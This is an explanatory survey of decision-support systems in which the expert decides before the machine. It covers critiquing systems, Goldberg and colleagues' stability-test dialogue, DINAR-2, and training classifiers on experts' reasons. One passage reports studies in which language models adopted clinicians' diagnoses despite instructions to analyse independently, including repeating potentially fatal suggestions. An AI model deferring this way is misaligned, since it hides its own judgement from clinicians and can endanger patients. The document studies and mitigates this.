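# Decision support in which the expert decides first: learning from explained decisions and explaining disagreement

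## What does it mean for the expert to decide first?

A decision-support system is software that helps a person decide, for example, whether a mole is malignant or which stop a delivery van should make next. In most such systems, the machine recommends a decision and the person approves it. In a smaller group, the expert first records a decision and the reasons for it. The machine then gives its own decision and reasons, and the expert compares the two before making the final decision. In some designs, the machine also learns from the result. Researchers in medicine, machine learning and human-computer interaction build and study these systems, and they lack a common vocabulary.

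### A diagnosis of flu

An explicit decision is one that an expert records, together with its reasons, before seeing the machine's answer. Goldberg, Pinsky and Galitsky (2021), in *A bi-directional adversarial explainability for decision support*, illustrate a system that requires such a decision with the case of a doctor examining a patient. The patient has a temperature of 100.6 °F (38.1 °C), a strong headache, strong chest discomfort, a stuffy nose and a sore throat, and the illness could be a cold, flu or an allergy. The doctor enters "flu" and marks the high temperature, the headache and the chest discomfort as the reasons before the software gives its answer. Elsewhere, the reasons may be a rule or a short text.

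The temperature, the headache and the other findings are features, the properties of a case that the machine takes as input. "Flu" is a label, one of a fixed set of possible answers. A classifier is a program that assigns labels to cases. Its builders train it on past cases with known labels, adjusting its internal parameters until its outputs match those labels as often as possible. In the notation of Goldberg and colleagues, a case is a list of feature values x = (x₁, …, xₙ). The classifier computes a confidence f(α, x) between 0 and 1 for every possible decision α, and outputs the decision with the highest confidence. If, for example, it gave this patient 0.5 for a cold, 0.4 for flu and 0.1 for an allergy, it would output "cold".

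A classifier's confidence score deserves trust only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that it is right in about 70% of the cases where its confidence is 0.7. *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems in which people and machines share a task, points out that classical training does not address calibration and often leads users to overestimate the machine.

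"Cold, 0.5" also gives a doctor little to argue with. An explanation adds the basis for the output, such as a score for each feature's influence or a rule that covers the case. It can also be a counterfactual, a version of the case changed as little as possible to produce a different decision from the machine. In the flu example, the doctor is asked to check the findings and downgrades the chest discomfort to mild. The software then outputs "cold" and reports that a diagnosis of flu would require a higher temperature, about 101.5 °F. This is a contrastive explanation, which answers the question "why this decision and not that one?" The alternative in that question is called the foil, and here it is the doctor's own diagnosis. Without the doctor's entry, the software would have to guess which alternative to address.

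The marked reasons also narrow the dispute. According to Goldberg and colleagues, normally flu causes a temperature of 100 to 102 °F and a cold causes one of 99.6 to 101.3 °F, so a reading of 100.6 °F fits both. Calling it "high" is therefore the doctor's judgement, which the two parties can now discuss instead of exchanging diagnoses.

### What each order asks of the person

In the expert-first order, the person commits to a decision before seeing the machine's recommendation, whereas in the machine-first order the person sees the recommendation before deciding. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) makes the same distinction between "human-first" and "AI-first" workflows, and describes the human's first answer as provisional, meaning that the person may still change it.

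Experts do different mental work depending on whether they or the machine answers first. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025), a review of 105 user studies, distinguishes predicting (solving the task from the case itself) from deciding (combining that information with any help received). When the machine answers first, the person may only need to decide. When the expert answers first, they must do both, and deciding includes weighing their own answer against the machine's. This order also leaves a record of what the expert thought unaided. The review found that simple patterns of interaction dominate the field, with little support for real exchange between people and machines.

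*From tool to teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders in a trial with 70 US physicians, who had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of the language model GPT-4 set up for joint diagnosis. One group pasted in the case and read the model's analysis before writing their own. The other group first worked out a full answer with ordinary reference tools, pasted it in with the case, read the model's second opinion, and then had to revise or keep their answer. Both groups could consult a synthesis of agreements and disagreements. Deciding first took an average of 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that chance could explain. When the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. That delay is tolerable in a clinic, but Goldberg and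 colleagues concede that their own procedure would not suit time-critical work such as driving a car.

The trial also showed that the physician's diagnoses can influence the model's. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the model had received them beforehand, against 3% when it had not. The model had been told to disregard the physician's input but did not always do so. The sample is small and the researchers chose the analysis after the fact, but the difference is large and fits the known tendency of language models to agree with their users. An expert-first system therefore has to compute the machine's answer without the expert's, as well as hide the machine's answer from the expert.

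### The loop

Put together, the full procedure has five steps.

1. The expert makes an explicit decision: "flu, because of high fever, strong headache and strong chest discomfort".
2. The machine computes its own decision from the features, and the software attaches an explanation.
3. The software compares the two, labels first and then reasons. Agreement on "flu" for unrelated reasons may deserve a second look as much as a plain clash does.
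4. The expert makes the final decision, keeping or changing the original one.
5. The machine trains on the case with its final label and, in some designs, on the reasons too.

Few systems contain all of these steps. The procedure of Goldberg and colleagues asks the expert for reasons at the start but ends with the expert's final judgement, without a training step. *Bridging the Gap in Hybrid Decision-Making Systems* (Mazzoni, Pellungrini and Guidotti, 2024) describes BRIDGET, a system designed to help a person label a stream of records, which trains a model but does not ask for reasons at the start. The user and the model label each record independently. If the labels differ, and the model's track record and confidence cast enough doubt on the user's label, the system offers the user the chance to switch. The user can request an explanation before deciding and always has the final say, and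 the model trains on the outcome immediately. This is skeptical learning, in which the system can challenge a label before training on it. The user gives reasons only later, when correcting a model that reached the right label for the wrong reasons. The paper presents the design and leaves testing to future work.

Training a model on an expert's decisions can teach it the expert's errors. Mazzoni and colleagues treat the user's final decision as the ground truth, the correct answer used to evaluate the model. Punzi and colleagues define the decision and the ground truth separately, because experts err. A doctor who habitually calls colds flu will train the model to do the same, and the model will then confirm the habit. The two become less independent, meaning that their errors fall on the same cases more often, so the model adds very little as a second opinion. The input can also reduce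 independence. "Strong chest discomfort" is the doctor's own grading, and a classifier that receives it inherits any bias in it.

### Explained decisions and observed ones

Most records of expert work contain no explicit decisions. A hospital database may list thousands of patients diagnosed with flu without recording whether the fever or the headache led to the diagnosis. These decisions are merely observed, so a machine can learn the reasons behind them only by inference.

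*An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models of expert decision making* (Holani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses the plans an expert chose to infer which rules of thumb the expert follows. Its method, inverse optimization, assumes that the expert chooses each plan x as if minimizing a cost c·x, minus a reward d for every rule of thumb that the plan respects, within known physical limits. The method searches for the values of c and d that make the expert's plans as close to optimal as possible, whereas ordinary optimization starts with c and d and searches for x. A large learned reward for a rule suggests that the expert follows it.

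They tried this on a simulated production planner who maximized returns but never allowed more than five products at any of three plants. Given 500 example plans and a list of candidate limits for each plant, the method put heavy weight on the limit of five at all three plants and reproduced unseen plans with a relative error below 0.005. When the researchers removed the list, the method weighted three possible objectives equally, which did not reveal the planner's goal.

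The same approach was then tested on real routes driven by Amazon delivery drivers, with 6,112 for training and 3,072 for testing. The drivers tended to finish one group of neighbouring zones before starting the next, rather than take the shortest tour. On Amazon's measure, where lower means closer to the driver's actual route, predictions from distance alone scored 0.0633. Learning travel costs between zones lowered the score to 0.0571, and adding rules that reward staying within a group lowered it to 0.0533.

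These predictions are good and the rules are readable, but Holani and colleagues had to supply the candidate rules, and the method can only choose among them. They could check the answer for the simulated planner because they had built the rule into it, but nobody asked the drivers for their reasons. A driver might stay within a group of zones because parking is scarce or because the parcels lie together in the van. Either reason would produce the same route, but the driver would need different advice depending on the reason when conditions change.

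An explicit decision would distinguish the two drivers, but it would take up their time and might not capture all of their reasoning. Holani and colleagues use observed decisions because experts often cannot put their reasoning into words, and a form that asks for reasons does not remove that difficulty. The doctor who marks fever and headache may have been swayed by the patient's pallor. Stated reasons are therefore better treated as evidence about the expert's thinking than as an exact record of it.

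### Where the loop stands among hybrid systems

Punzi and colleagues sort systems that combine human and machine decisions into three classes and illustrate each with a dermatologist who screens skin images for melanoma.

In human oversight, the simplest form of the machine-first order, the machine labels every image and the dermatologist accepts or rejects each label. The weak point is the dermatologist, who may distrust a good machine after seeing it fail once, or may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough.

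Systems that learn to abstain pass hard cases to a person, using a routing function that sends each image either to the machine or to the dermatologist. In the simpler version, learning to reject, the penalty is 1 for a wrong label and a fixed amount R for withholding a label, so the machine should withhold a label whenever its chance of error exceeds R. Learning to defer replaces the fixed penalty with an estimate of how well the dermatologist would do on that image, so the builders need the dermatologist's past answers as well as the correct ones. In both versions, only one party's answer counts for any given image, so the system has no pair of decisions to compare and no disagreement to explain.

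In the remaining class, learning together, each side reveals its reasoning and adjusts to the other's. Punzi and colleagues distinguish arrangements in which the machine keeps control from those in which the person does. Active learning, where the machine chooses which cases to ask an expert about, is an example of the first, and the expert-first loop belongs with the second. The fit is imperfect because the classification is based on how much the two parties exchange and doesn't specify who commits first. In the survey's own melanoma example for this class, the dermatologist receives the machine's hypotheses and then corrects them.

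A system can also move between classes. Once BRIDGET's model has seen enough records and matched the user's decisions well enough, the user may hand over command. From then on, the expert no longer decides first. The model labels most records alone and involves the user again when its confidence is low, and on some randomly chosen records to guard against overreliance.

### Two claims

Advocates of the loop expect it to improve the final decision and preserve the expert's skill and sense of responsibility. They expect better decisions because a person who has already worked through the case will examine the machine's answer more critically, and because a disagreement draws attention to the features that matter. Goldberg and colleagues worry that people who approve machine decisions all day lose their sense of responsibility and eventually their expertise. This loss of unaided ability is usually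 called deskilling. They argue that having to decide first keeps experts using their knowledge and leaves the decision to them.

Both benefits are hypotheses. Goldberg and colleagues say that their own experiments do not prove the value of an initial decision. They also describe how the loop could do harm. If the machine is more accurate than the expert, the first decision becomes a formality, and an expert who defends it out of pride may end up with a worse result than the machine alone. One benefit can therefore occur without the other, so each needs its own test. Researchers could test whether deciding first improves final decisions by having the same experts use the same machine, deciding either before or after they see its answer. Testing whether it helps experts work without the machine would require taking the machine away after months of use and seeing how well the experts manage.

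## How does a system work when the expert answers before the machine?

Software that waits for the expert's decision dates from the early 1980s, when Perry Miller built ATTENDING, a program that took a physician's plan for anaesthesia as input and critiqued it. Programs like ATTENDING are called critiquing systems. Many other medical programs gave recommendations instead, and Miller (1983) objected in *Medical Plan-Analysis* that such programs in effect try to tell physicians how to practise medicine.

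### Critiquing a physician's plan

*Artificial Intelligence Research in Anesthesia and Intensive Care* (Rennels and Miller, 1988) describes ATTENDING, a program that commented on a physician's anaesthetic plan. The physician first described the patient, the operation and the planned anaesthetic by choosing from menus. The program stored the possible choices as a network. Each link was an action, such as inducing anaesthesia with a particular drug, and had a list of risks. A complete path through the network was a full plan. ATTENDING followed the physician's path, looked for other paths with fewer risks for that patient, and assembled its comments into English prose. When a physician proposed thiopental for a man with severe asthma and possibly low blood volume, the program warned of airway spasm and a fall in blood pressure. It suggested ketamine, which widens the airways and supports blood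 pressure, but left the choice to the physician. Trainee anaesthetists used ATTENDING experimentally, but it remained a research prototype.

Hagglund (1993), in *Introducing expert critiquing systems*, distinguishes two kinds of critic. An analytical critic evaluates parts of the user's proposal, and a differential critic compares the proposal with a standard solution. Both are usually harder to build than an ordinary advice program, because they need enough knowledge to judge many possible proposals as well as to find a good one. But a critic can be useful even when it covers only part of a field or when experts disagree, because it does not have to commit to a single answer.

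ATTENDING received the physician's plan but not the reasons for it, so it could not distinguish a considered risk from an oversight. Its successor for patients on ventilators, VQ-ATTENDING, used rules to infer which treatment goals applied, but Rennels and Miller left open what it should do when the physician had other goals. In Rotterdam, van der Lei built HyperCritic, which took general practitioners' decisions about high blood pressure from their computer records and required no other input from them (*Critiquing Based on Computer-Stored Medical Records*, 1991). This saves the physician's time, but the program must infer what the physician was trying to achieve, which van der Lei considers central to a critique.

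*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a system that also works from the record. At Penda Health, a group of clinics in Nairobi, a tool called AI Consult reads the clinicians' notes in the background at set points during a visit. It shows green when no action is needed, yellow for advice, and red for a problem that the clinician must review before going on.

### The seven steps

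Goldberg and colleagues ask the expert directly for reasons and use them to choose what to question. Their dialogue specifies the steps between the expert's first decision and the final one. Let v = (v₁, …, vₙ) be the values the expert enters for the n features of a case, and let e be the expert's decision. As before, f is the classifier's confidence in each possible decision. Let c be the decision with the highest confidence on the values as entered.

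1. The expert enters the values v.
2. The expert records the decision e without help.
3. The expert marks the m features that mattered most to that decision.
4. The software tests whether e would survive small errors in the marked features, without showing the classifier's answer. If it would, the dialogue skips to step 6.
5. If e would not survive, the software names one suspicious value, and the expert can correct it, change the decision or keep both.
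6. The software shows the classifier's decision. If this differs from e, the software also shows which features account for the difference.
7. The expert tries out other values to see how the classifier responds, and then makes the final decision.

The expert and the software both explain a decision, the expert in step 3 and the software in step 6. The software also probes the expert's decision in step 5, and the expert probes the classifier's in step 7.

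*Framework for Interaction Between Expert Users and Machine Learning Systems* (Goldberg, Galitsky and Weisburd, 2019) describes a version of the design and illustrates its last step with a hiker who thinks she has seen a wolf. The classifier's answer is dog. She asks what the answer would be if the tail had pointed down instead of straight out, and it is still dog. With the tail down and a speed of 45 km/h instead of 60, the answer changes to wolf. She can then consider how well she saw the tail and judged the speed.

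### The stability test

Any value the expert enters may be wrong, so each feature has an error range, Ω(vᵢ), which contains all the values that could be true given the one entered. The range allows for both measurement error and the expert's bias.

The software varies the marked features within their error ranges and keeps all the others as entered. Goldberg and colleagues limit the test this way because they expect bias to be most likely in the features the expert focused on. In the 2019 version, the software runs the classifier on combinations of values from a grid. The decision e is stable unless a rival decision r has a higher confidence for at least one combination x, so that f(r, x) > f(e, x). When there are several such combinations, the software picks the one that changes the fewest marked features.

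In the flu case, the doctor diagnosed flu and marked the temperature of 100.6 °F, the strong headache and the strong chest discomfort. This example assumes error ranges of 100.2 to 101.0 °F for the temperature, moderate to strong for the headache and mild to strong for the chest discomfort. Goldberg and colleagues give no confidences for this case, so the ones below are invented, but the decisions in the first row and the last two rows match theirs.

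| Version of the case | Flu | Cold | Allergy | Classifier's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As entered | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | Flu |
| Temperature 100.2 °F | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.05 | Flu |
| Moderate headache | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | Flu |
| Mild chest discomfort | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.05 | Cold |
| Mild chest discomfort and 101.5 °F | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.05 | Flu |

Given the values as entered, the classifier agrees with the doctor. But changing only chest discomfort from strong to mild, which is within the error range, changes the classifier's diagnosis from flu to a cold, so the diagnosis is unstable. Here c is flu and r is a cold. Goldberg and colleagues use the same symbol for both, which makes their description hard to follow, because the software can challenge a doctor even when the classifier agrees with the doctor.

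The test depends heavily on what the expert marks, because the software is supposed to vary only marked findings. If the doctor had graded the chest discomfort too high but not marked it, the software would never have varied that grade. Goldberg and colleagues break this rule in their illustration, where the unmarked sore throat changes from moderate to strong. The test also depends on the error ranges. Wide ranges make almost every decision unstable, so the software would interrupt constantly, while very narrow ones would make the test pointless.

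### One question at a time

The software now prompts the expert to check the marked feature that differs most between the case as entered and the version that favours the rival. In the flu case, only the chest discomfort differs, so the software flags that value as somewhat inconsistent with flu and prompts the doctor to check it, without mentioning a cold.

A different rule applies when the classifier already disagrees on the values as entered. Suppose the doctor had graded the chest discomfort as mild from the start and still diagnosed flu. For each feature i, the software finds the typical value pᵢ, which gives the expert's decision the highest confidence when all the other features stay the same. It then calculates how far the confidence in the classifier's decision would fall if the feature had that value:

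dropᵢ = f(c, v) − f(c, v with pᵢ in place of vᵢ)

The software asks about the feature that produces the largest drop in confidence. With the invented numbers, changing mild chest discomfort to strong would lower the confidence in a cold from 0.53 to 0.40. Raising the temperature to 101.5 °F would lower it only to 0.46, so the software would again ask about the chest discomfort. The printed formula for pᵢ needs a small correction, because it takes a maximum over a feature's possible values without letting the feature vary.

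Goldberg and colleagues withhold the classifier's answer at this point because they do not want the expert to switch to it without thinking. Instead, the software asks about one finding, which sends the expert back to the patient. The question reveals little about the classifier's answer, since the software asks such questions even when the classifier agrees with the expert. Goldberg and colleagues want to provoke some conflict in that case too, because they believe it helps the expert reach the best decision.

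However, the software asks only about values whose correction would favour another decision, never about those whose correction would strengthen the expert's. A doctor who faces several such questions in a row may start to adjust the gradings to satisfy the software. The dialogue therefore moves on to step 6 after three rounds at most. In the published article, Goldberg and colleagues explain this limit as a way to avoid putting too much pressure on the user, whereas in the manuscript they wrote that it was meant to avoid an overly long interaction. Both are good reasons, but they call for different tests. Timing the dialogue would show whether three rounds take too long, but only a comparison of experts' gradings before and after the questions would show whether three rounds push them too hard.

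### Putting features on one scale

To find the version of a case closest to the original, the software has to compare changes in features that have no common unit, such as a degree of temperature and a grade of headache. Goldberg and colleagues solve this by measuring how normal each value is. Experts in the field set the thresholds that divide each feature into normal, abnormal and strongly deviant ranges, and the software converts every value to a position on that scale.

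The published formulas need repair. Goldberg and colleagues announce four thresholds but use five, leave a gap between the lowest two and omit several brackets, and the manuscript has the same errors. The 2019 formulas have their brackets but keep the gap, and they add a jump, because a value at the top threshold scores 4 by one formula and 5 by the next. Merging the lowest two thresholds and keeping the 2021 formula for the top range removes both problems. With thresholds a₁ < a₂ < a₃ < a₄, a positive value x then has the scaled value s(x):

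- below a₁ (strong deviation): s(x) = x / a₁
- from a₁ to a₂ (abnormally low): s(x) = 1 + (x − a₁) / (a₂ − a₁)
- from a₂ to a₃ (normal): s(x) = 2 + (x − a₂) / (a₃ − a₂)
- from a₃ to a₄ (abnormally high): s(x) = 3 + (x − a₃) / (a₄ − a₃)
- above a₄ (strong deviation): s(x) = 3 + x / a₄

A normal value therefore falls between 2 and 3. The distance between two cases is the straight-line distance between their scaled values, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences for each feature. If a feature isn't numerical, each of its possible values gets a fixed position on the scale. For example, white wolf fur scores 1, grey 2, black 3 and any other colour 4.

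The thresholds depend on the decision being considered, because a value that is normal in one disease can be abnormal in another. The general normal range for body temperature is 96.9 to 99.5 °F, and the abnormally high range runs from there to 101.3 °F, so the patient's 100.6 °F scores about 3.6. Among flu patients, where 100 to 102 °F is normal, it scores 2 + 0.6/2 = 2.3. Among patients with a cold, where 99.6 to 101.3 °F is normal, it scores 2 + 1.0/1.7, or about 2.6.

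The scale has a weakness at its ends, where making a value more extreme adds almost nothing to the distance. On the general scale, the 1.7 degrees from 99.6 to 101.3 °F add a full point, but the next 3.7 degrees, up to a dangerous 105 °F, add less than 0.04. A search for the nearest case could therefore return a needlessly extreme one.

### The nearest case on which the machine would agree

After the doctor downgrades the chest discomfort but keeps the diagnosis of flu, the software shows the classifier's diagnosis of a cold and searches for the counterfactual.

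It starts by drawing random cases around the doctor's, with a standard deviation of 1 for each scaled feature. It keeps those in which the expert's decision narrowly beats the classifier's, which means that for a small number ε

−ε < f(c, x) − f(e, x) < 0

From these it takes the case closest to the doctor's. It then draws more cases in a small cube around that one, moves to any that is closer to the doctor's, and repeats this until the distance stops falling. The last row of the table would qualify with ε = 0.05, since the confidence in a cold minus the confidence in flu is 0.46 − 0.49 = −0.03. The software reports that row's temperature, 101.5 °F, to the doctor. It fits the published ranges, because it is still normal for flu but just too high for a cold.

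Goldberg and colleagues give two rules for choosing which features to report, and these can select different features. The first selects the features that changed most on the scale, which here means the temperature. The second selects those that changed by at least 1 in either direction, although the printed formula lacks the absolute value this requires. On the flu scale, the temperature moves only from 2.3 to 2.75, too little for the second rule. They say to use the scale for a cold at this step, and the temperature might qualify on that scale, but this depends on where strong deviation begins for a cold, which they do not specify. The first rule is safer because it always selects at least one feature.

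If the required change is smaller than the measurement error, Goldberg and colleagues treat the expert and the machine as agreeing after all. They also acknowledge that the search may find an impossible case, and leave experts to set conditions that exclude such cases. A random search can miss the nearest case, so "flu would require 101.5 °F" means only that the software found nothing closer.

### What the classifier does with the expert's decision

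The expert's decision determines the questions and the explanation in the dialogue, but it is not an input to f, which scores only the features. If the doctor had entered the same findings but diagnosed an allergy, the classifier would have given the same confidences.

The classifier does not train on the expert's decision. A doctor who overrules it for a good reason will therefore disagree with it again over the next similar patient, but the classifier stays independent of the doctor's bad habits.

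Language models lack this separation if they receive the expert's decision along with the case. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published case records. Each model first diagnosed the case alone, then received it again with a clinician's diagnoses and proposed next steps, and an instruction to do its own analysis. When the input came from an expert, the share of runs in which the model listed at least three of the clinician's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%.

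Whether this drift helped depended on whether the clinician was right. When the clinician's list contained the correct diagnosis, the models included it more often, by 20.4 percentage points on average, although some of that gain was copying. When the clinician had missed it, the models included it less often, by 5.4 points on average. GPT-4o dropped by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. GPT-4o also repeated 77.8% of the clinician's suggestions that reviewers had rated as potentially fatal.

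Lopez and colleagues reduced the harm by telling the models that the clinician was uncertain. They also ran each case 20 times and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs, which cut how often the models repeated potentially fatal suggestions from an average of 32.1% to 5.3%. If the system instead stores the model's answer to the case before showing it the expert's reasons, the model can still use those reasons afterwards to explain the difference, as in step 6.

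### DINAR-2

Goldberg and colleagues' main practical example is DINAR-2, which helps physicians assess emergency calls about seriously ill children. The air-ambulance centre in Yekaterinburg, Russia, began using it in 1989. The centre serves a large region and flights can take a long time to arrive, so its physicians also advise local doctors remotely. DINAR-2 uses rules to identify groups of symptoms, then the type of illness from eight classes, then its severity on a scale of three to five levels. It also helps physicians choose a course of action and a hospital.

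Much of the information comes from the local doctor's impressions, which can make a child seem more or less ill than they are. The developers therefore gave every subjective input an error range in advance. The physician at the centre proposes a diagnosis in consultation with the local doctor. DINAR-2 then varies the subjective inputs within their ranges to see whether its diagnosis still matches the physician's. If not, it starts a dialogue to clarify the case. Because the ranges cover all subjective inputs, this test does not depend on which features the physician considers important.

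According to Goldberg and colleagues, 39 centres in Russia, Kazakhstan and Belarus adopted the system, and it has remained in use since. In 2017 it helped assess 537 cases in the Yekaterinburg region. In 131 of them (24%), remote diagnosis and advice were enough, and no air ambulance had to fly.

Goldberg and colleagues regard this long history as confirmation that the approach is effective. It does suggest that physicians found the system worth using, which was true of few early critiquing systems. But Goldberg and colleagues report no control group, so it is unclear how many of the 131 flights a physician with a telephone would have avoided without the system. They also do not report how often the diagnoses were right or how often a question from DINAR-2 changed one. In the 2019 version, they say that DINAR-2 contains only "some features" of their approach, so its record is not a test of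 the full seven steps.

### Limits

The expert may have to answer three rounds of questions before seeing the machine's decision, so the dialogue does not suit urgent work. In 2019, Goldberg and colleagues called the approach unnecessary when the machine is more accurate than the expert. They first warned in 2021 that it could do harm in such cases.

An expert-first system does not need the whole procedure. The stability test and the explanation in step 6 can each be used without the other. A hospital with little time could drop the questions and still have the doctor decide first. In 2019, however, Goldberg and colleagues considered both the test and the explanation necessary when there are more than two possible decisions and the inputs are uncertain, as in the flu case.

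They also point out that their error ranges are a simplification. The test treats every value inside a range as equally possible and every value outside it as impossible, but small errors are usually more common than large ones. If three marked features must all be wrong by the maximum amount before a rival decision wins, the expert's decision is probably sound, but the software will still question it. A version that weighted each combination by its probability could limit its questions to the decisions most likely to change.

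## What can a machine learn from a decision with reasons that it cannot learn from the decision alone?

In the seven-step dialogue, the doctor's reasons help determine which finding the software questions, but the classifier does not train on them. Training on the reasons could rule out some errors that labels alone cannot, as an example with four invented patients shows.

| Patient | Temperature | Clinic | Diagnosis | Doctor's reason |
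|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101.8 °F | North | Flu | High temperature |
| 2 | 101.5 °F | North | Flu | High temperature |
| 3 | 99.7 °F | South | Cold | Temperature barely raised |
| 4 | 99.9 °F | South | Cold | Temperature barely raised |

The rules "flu if the temperature is above 101 °F" and "flu if the patient came to the north clinic" both fit all four diagnoses. A thousand more diagnoses would not distinguish them if all the patients at the north clinic, and no others, had temperatures above 101 °F. That would take a patient for whom the rules differ, such as one with a temperature of 99.8 °F at the north clinic. The doctor's reasons favour the temperature rule even without such a patient, so reasons can make up for cases that are missing from the training data.

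Real records contain such coincidences. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) cites a model that was meant to prioritize pneumonia patients and treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. Pneumonia is more dangerous for people with asthma, but hospitals had given them better care, so their recorded outcomes were good.

### Marking features as irrelevant

Ross and colleagues trained a neural network to sort coloured images of five by five pixels into two classes. In one class, the four corner pixels had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row had three different colours. In the other class, neither was true, so either rule was enough to tell the classes apart. The network learned the corner rule every time. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, it learned the top-row rule instead.

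Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a number that grows with its errors on the labels. Ross and colleagues add a penalty for using marked features:

loss = label error + λ₁ · Σ (A(n, d) · g(n, d))² + λ₂ · Σ θ²

Here A(n, d) is 1 if the expert marked feature d as irrelevant to case n, and 0 otherwise. The input gradient g(n, d) measures how strongly the network's output responds to a tiny change in that feature. The last term keeps the network's parameters θ small, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the two penalties. A strong influence from a marked feature raises the loss, so training weakens that influence. Ross and colleagues prefer a penalty to deleting the feature because an expert's marks may be imprecise.

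They also tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, after adding a grey patch to a corner of each image. In the training images the shade of the patch depended on the digit, but in the test images it was random. The network scored 99.6% in training and 55% in the test, against 96% on the original images. Marking the patches as irrelevant brought the test score back to the original level.

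Reasons can also reduce the number of examples a machine needs. On the small coloured images, the network needed almost 10,000 labelled examples to reach 95% accuracy, but fewer than 100 when the researchers marked everything except the corners as irrelevant. Marking only the corners as irrelevant lowered accuracy until the training set was large enough, perhaps because the top-row rule is harder to learn.

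This method does not quite fit the reasons in an explicit decision. The doctor with the flu patient marked the features that mattered most, and a feature left unmarked may still matter a little. Treating every unmarked feature as irrelevant would attribute to the doctor a claim the doctor did not make. The penalty also cannot express the correction that the pneumonia model needed, which is that asthma is relevant but raises the risk instead of lowering it. Ross and colleagues leave for future work marks that specify the direction of a feature's effect.

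### Predicting the expert's reasons

A penalty changes which features a classifier uses, but does not teach it to give reasons. *TED* (Codella, Hind and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that does, called Teaching Explanations for Decisions. Ordinary training data pair a case X with a decision Y, and TED adds the expert's reason E. The reason can be a phrase such as "insufficient salary" and need not refer to any feature in the data.

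The simplest version combines the decision and the reason into one label. Suppose doctors gave treatment A to four patients, two for reason 1 and two for reason 2. The patients are then labeled A1, A1, A2 and A2 instead of all being labeled A. Any ordinary classifier can train on these labels, and the software splits each predicted label back into a treatment and a reason.

Codella and colleagues tested this on 4,520 tic-tac-toe positions. A fixed list of rules chose each move and supplied one of four reasons: win, block, threaten, or take an empty square. The nine squares and four reasons gave 36 combined labels. A network trained on moves alone chose the right move in 96.5% of the test positions. One trained on both moves and reasons chose the right move in 97.4% and gave the right reason in 96.3%. The 0.9-point gain in correct moves is small, about four moves in a test set of about 452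 positions.

Their other test used about 10,000 home loan applications. The reasons came from two rules that predicted repayment correctly 72% of the time, and the researchers changed the repayment labels that didn't match the rules. When the classifier was also trained on the reasons, its accuracy on the decisions rose from 99.2% to 99.6%, and its accuracy on the reasons was 99.4%. Codella and colleagues acknowledge that these figures may be artificially high. The test shows that a classifier can reproduce reasons that follow simple logic, but loan officers may be less consistent than the rules.

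TED also requires a reason for every training case. Hind, Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions*, relax this requirement. They train a model on the explained cases to predict the reason from the case and the decision, use it to fill in the missing reasons, and then apply TED. Accuracy fell only slightly when 10% of the cases had reasons, and moderately when 1% did. They also blurred the rules to imitate loan officers who disagree about where medium debt becomes high debt. Accuracy then declined gradually, and the better classifiers stayed close to the best possible score.

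The choice of classifier mattered more. With many possible reasons, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, stayed near 100% on both decisions and reasons. LightGBM, another tree-based method, was unstable, and adding reasons to its training sometimes lowered its score on decisions by 40 points. All the reasons again came from rules, some written by one of the researchers, an experienced manager. Hind and colleagues suggest that a model may not need many examples to learn such logical reasons.

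Krukrubo, Odede and Olusegun (2025), in *Augmenting Intelligence*, reduce the expert's work differently. To predict which customers will leave a company, they use software to find general patterns among customers who stay. An expert then adds rules for specific risks, such as late payment. With four expert rules, the system predicted both the decision and the reason correctly for 94.0% of customers, against 92.9% for a version with eight expert rules and no automatic ones. But the two versions had different sets of reasons to predict, so the small difference does not show that four rules are better than eight.

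TED predicts the reason the expert would have given, which need not describe how the classifier reached its decision. For example, a classifier could use postcodes to identify the applicants whom experts reject for "insufficient salary" and still output salary as the reason. When the expert compares their own reasons with the classifier's, the two may therefore match even though the decisions were based on different grounds.

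### Reasons from fraud analysts

Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues (2020), in *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge*, connect reasons and decisions more closely, and they collected the reasons from working experts. Their system, JOEL, helps analysts at the fraud-detection company Feedzai review online payments. Its network first scores a payment on 12 concepts that analysts use, such as "suspicious email" or "good customer history". The decision layer then uses only these scores to judge whether the payment is fraudulent. Training reduces errors in the concept scores and the fraud decisions at the same time.

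The network needed far more examples than analysts could label, so Balayan and colleagues linked the company's existing fraud rules to concepts through about 300 associations and used them to label 9.3 million payments automatically. Three analysts then reviewed 1,561 payments and recorded a decision and the relevant concepts for each. The researchers used 1,000 of these for further training and model selection and kept 561 for testing.

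They measured success by AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random payment with the concept than to a random payment without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The average AUC over the 12 concepts rose from 0.539 before the analysts' input to 0.613 after it. "Suspicious items" improved from 0.291 to 0.712, but four concepts got worse, and four ended below 0.5. Three of the four that ended below 0.5 were signs of a legitimate payment, which the old rules had hardly covered.

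Balayan and colleagues suspect that the analysts understood some concepts differently, and the analysts' accuracy was only about 0.6 in a preliminary check. The AUC measures agreement with the analysts' marks, so a higher value does not mean that the marks were right. The effect on fraud decisions also remains open, because the comparison before and after the analysts' input covers only the concepts. A follow-up, *Weakly Supervised Multi-task Learning for Concept-based Explainability* (2021), combined the automatic labels with a small set of expert ones and improved fraud decisions with little or no decline in concept prediction.

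In daily use, JOEL follows the machine-first order, so analysts see its score and concepts before they answer. Their reasons may therefore repeat the machine's, and training on those reasons would reduce independence.

### Naming the difference between two cases

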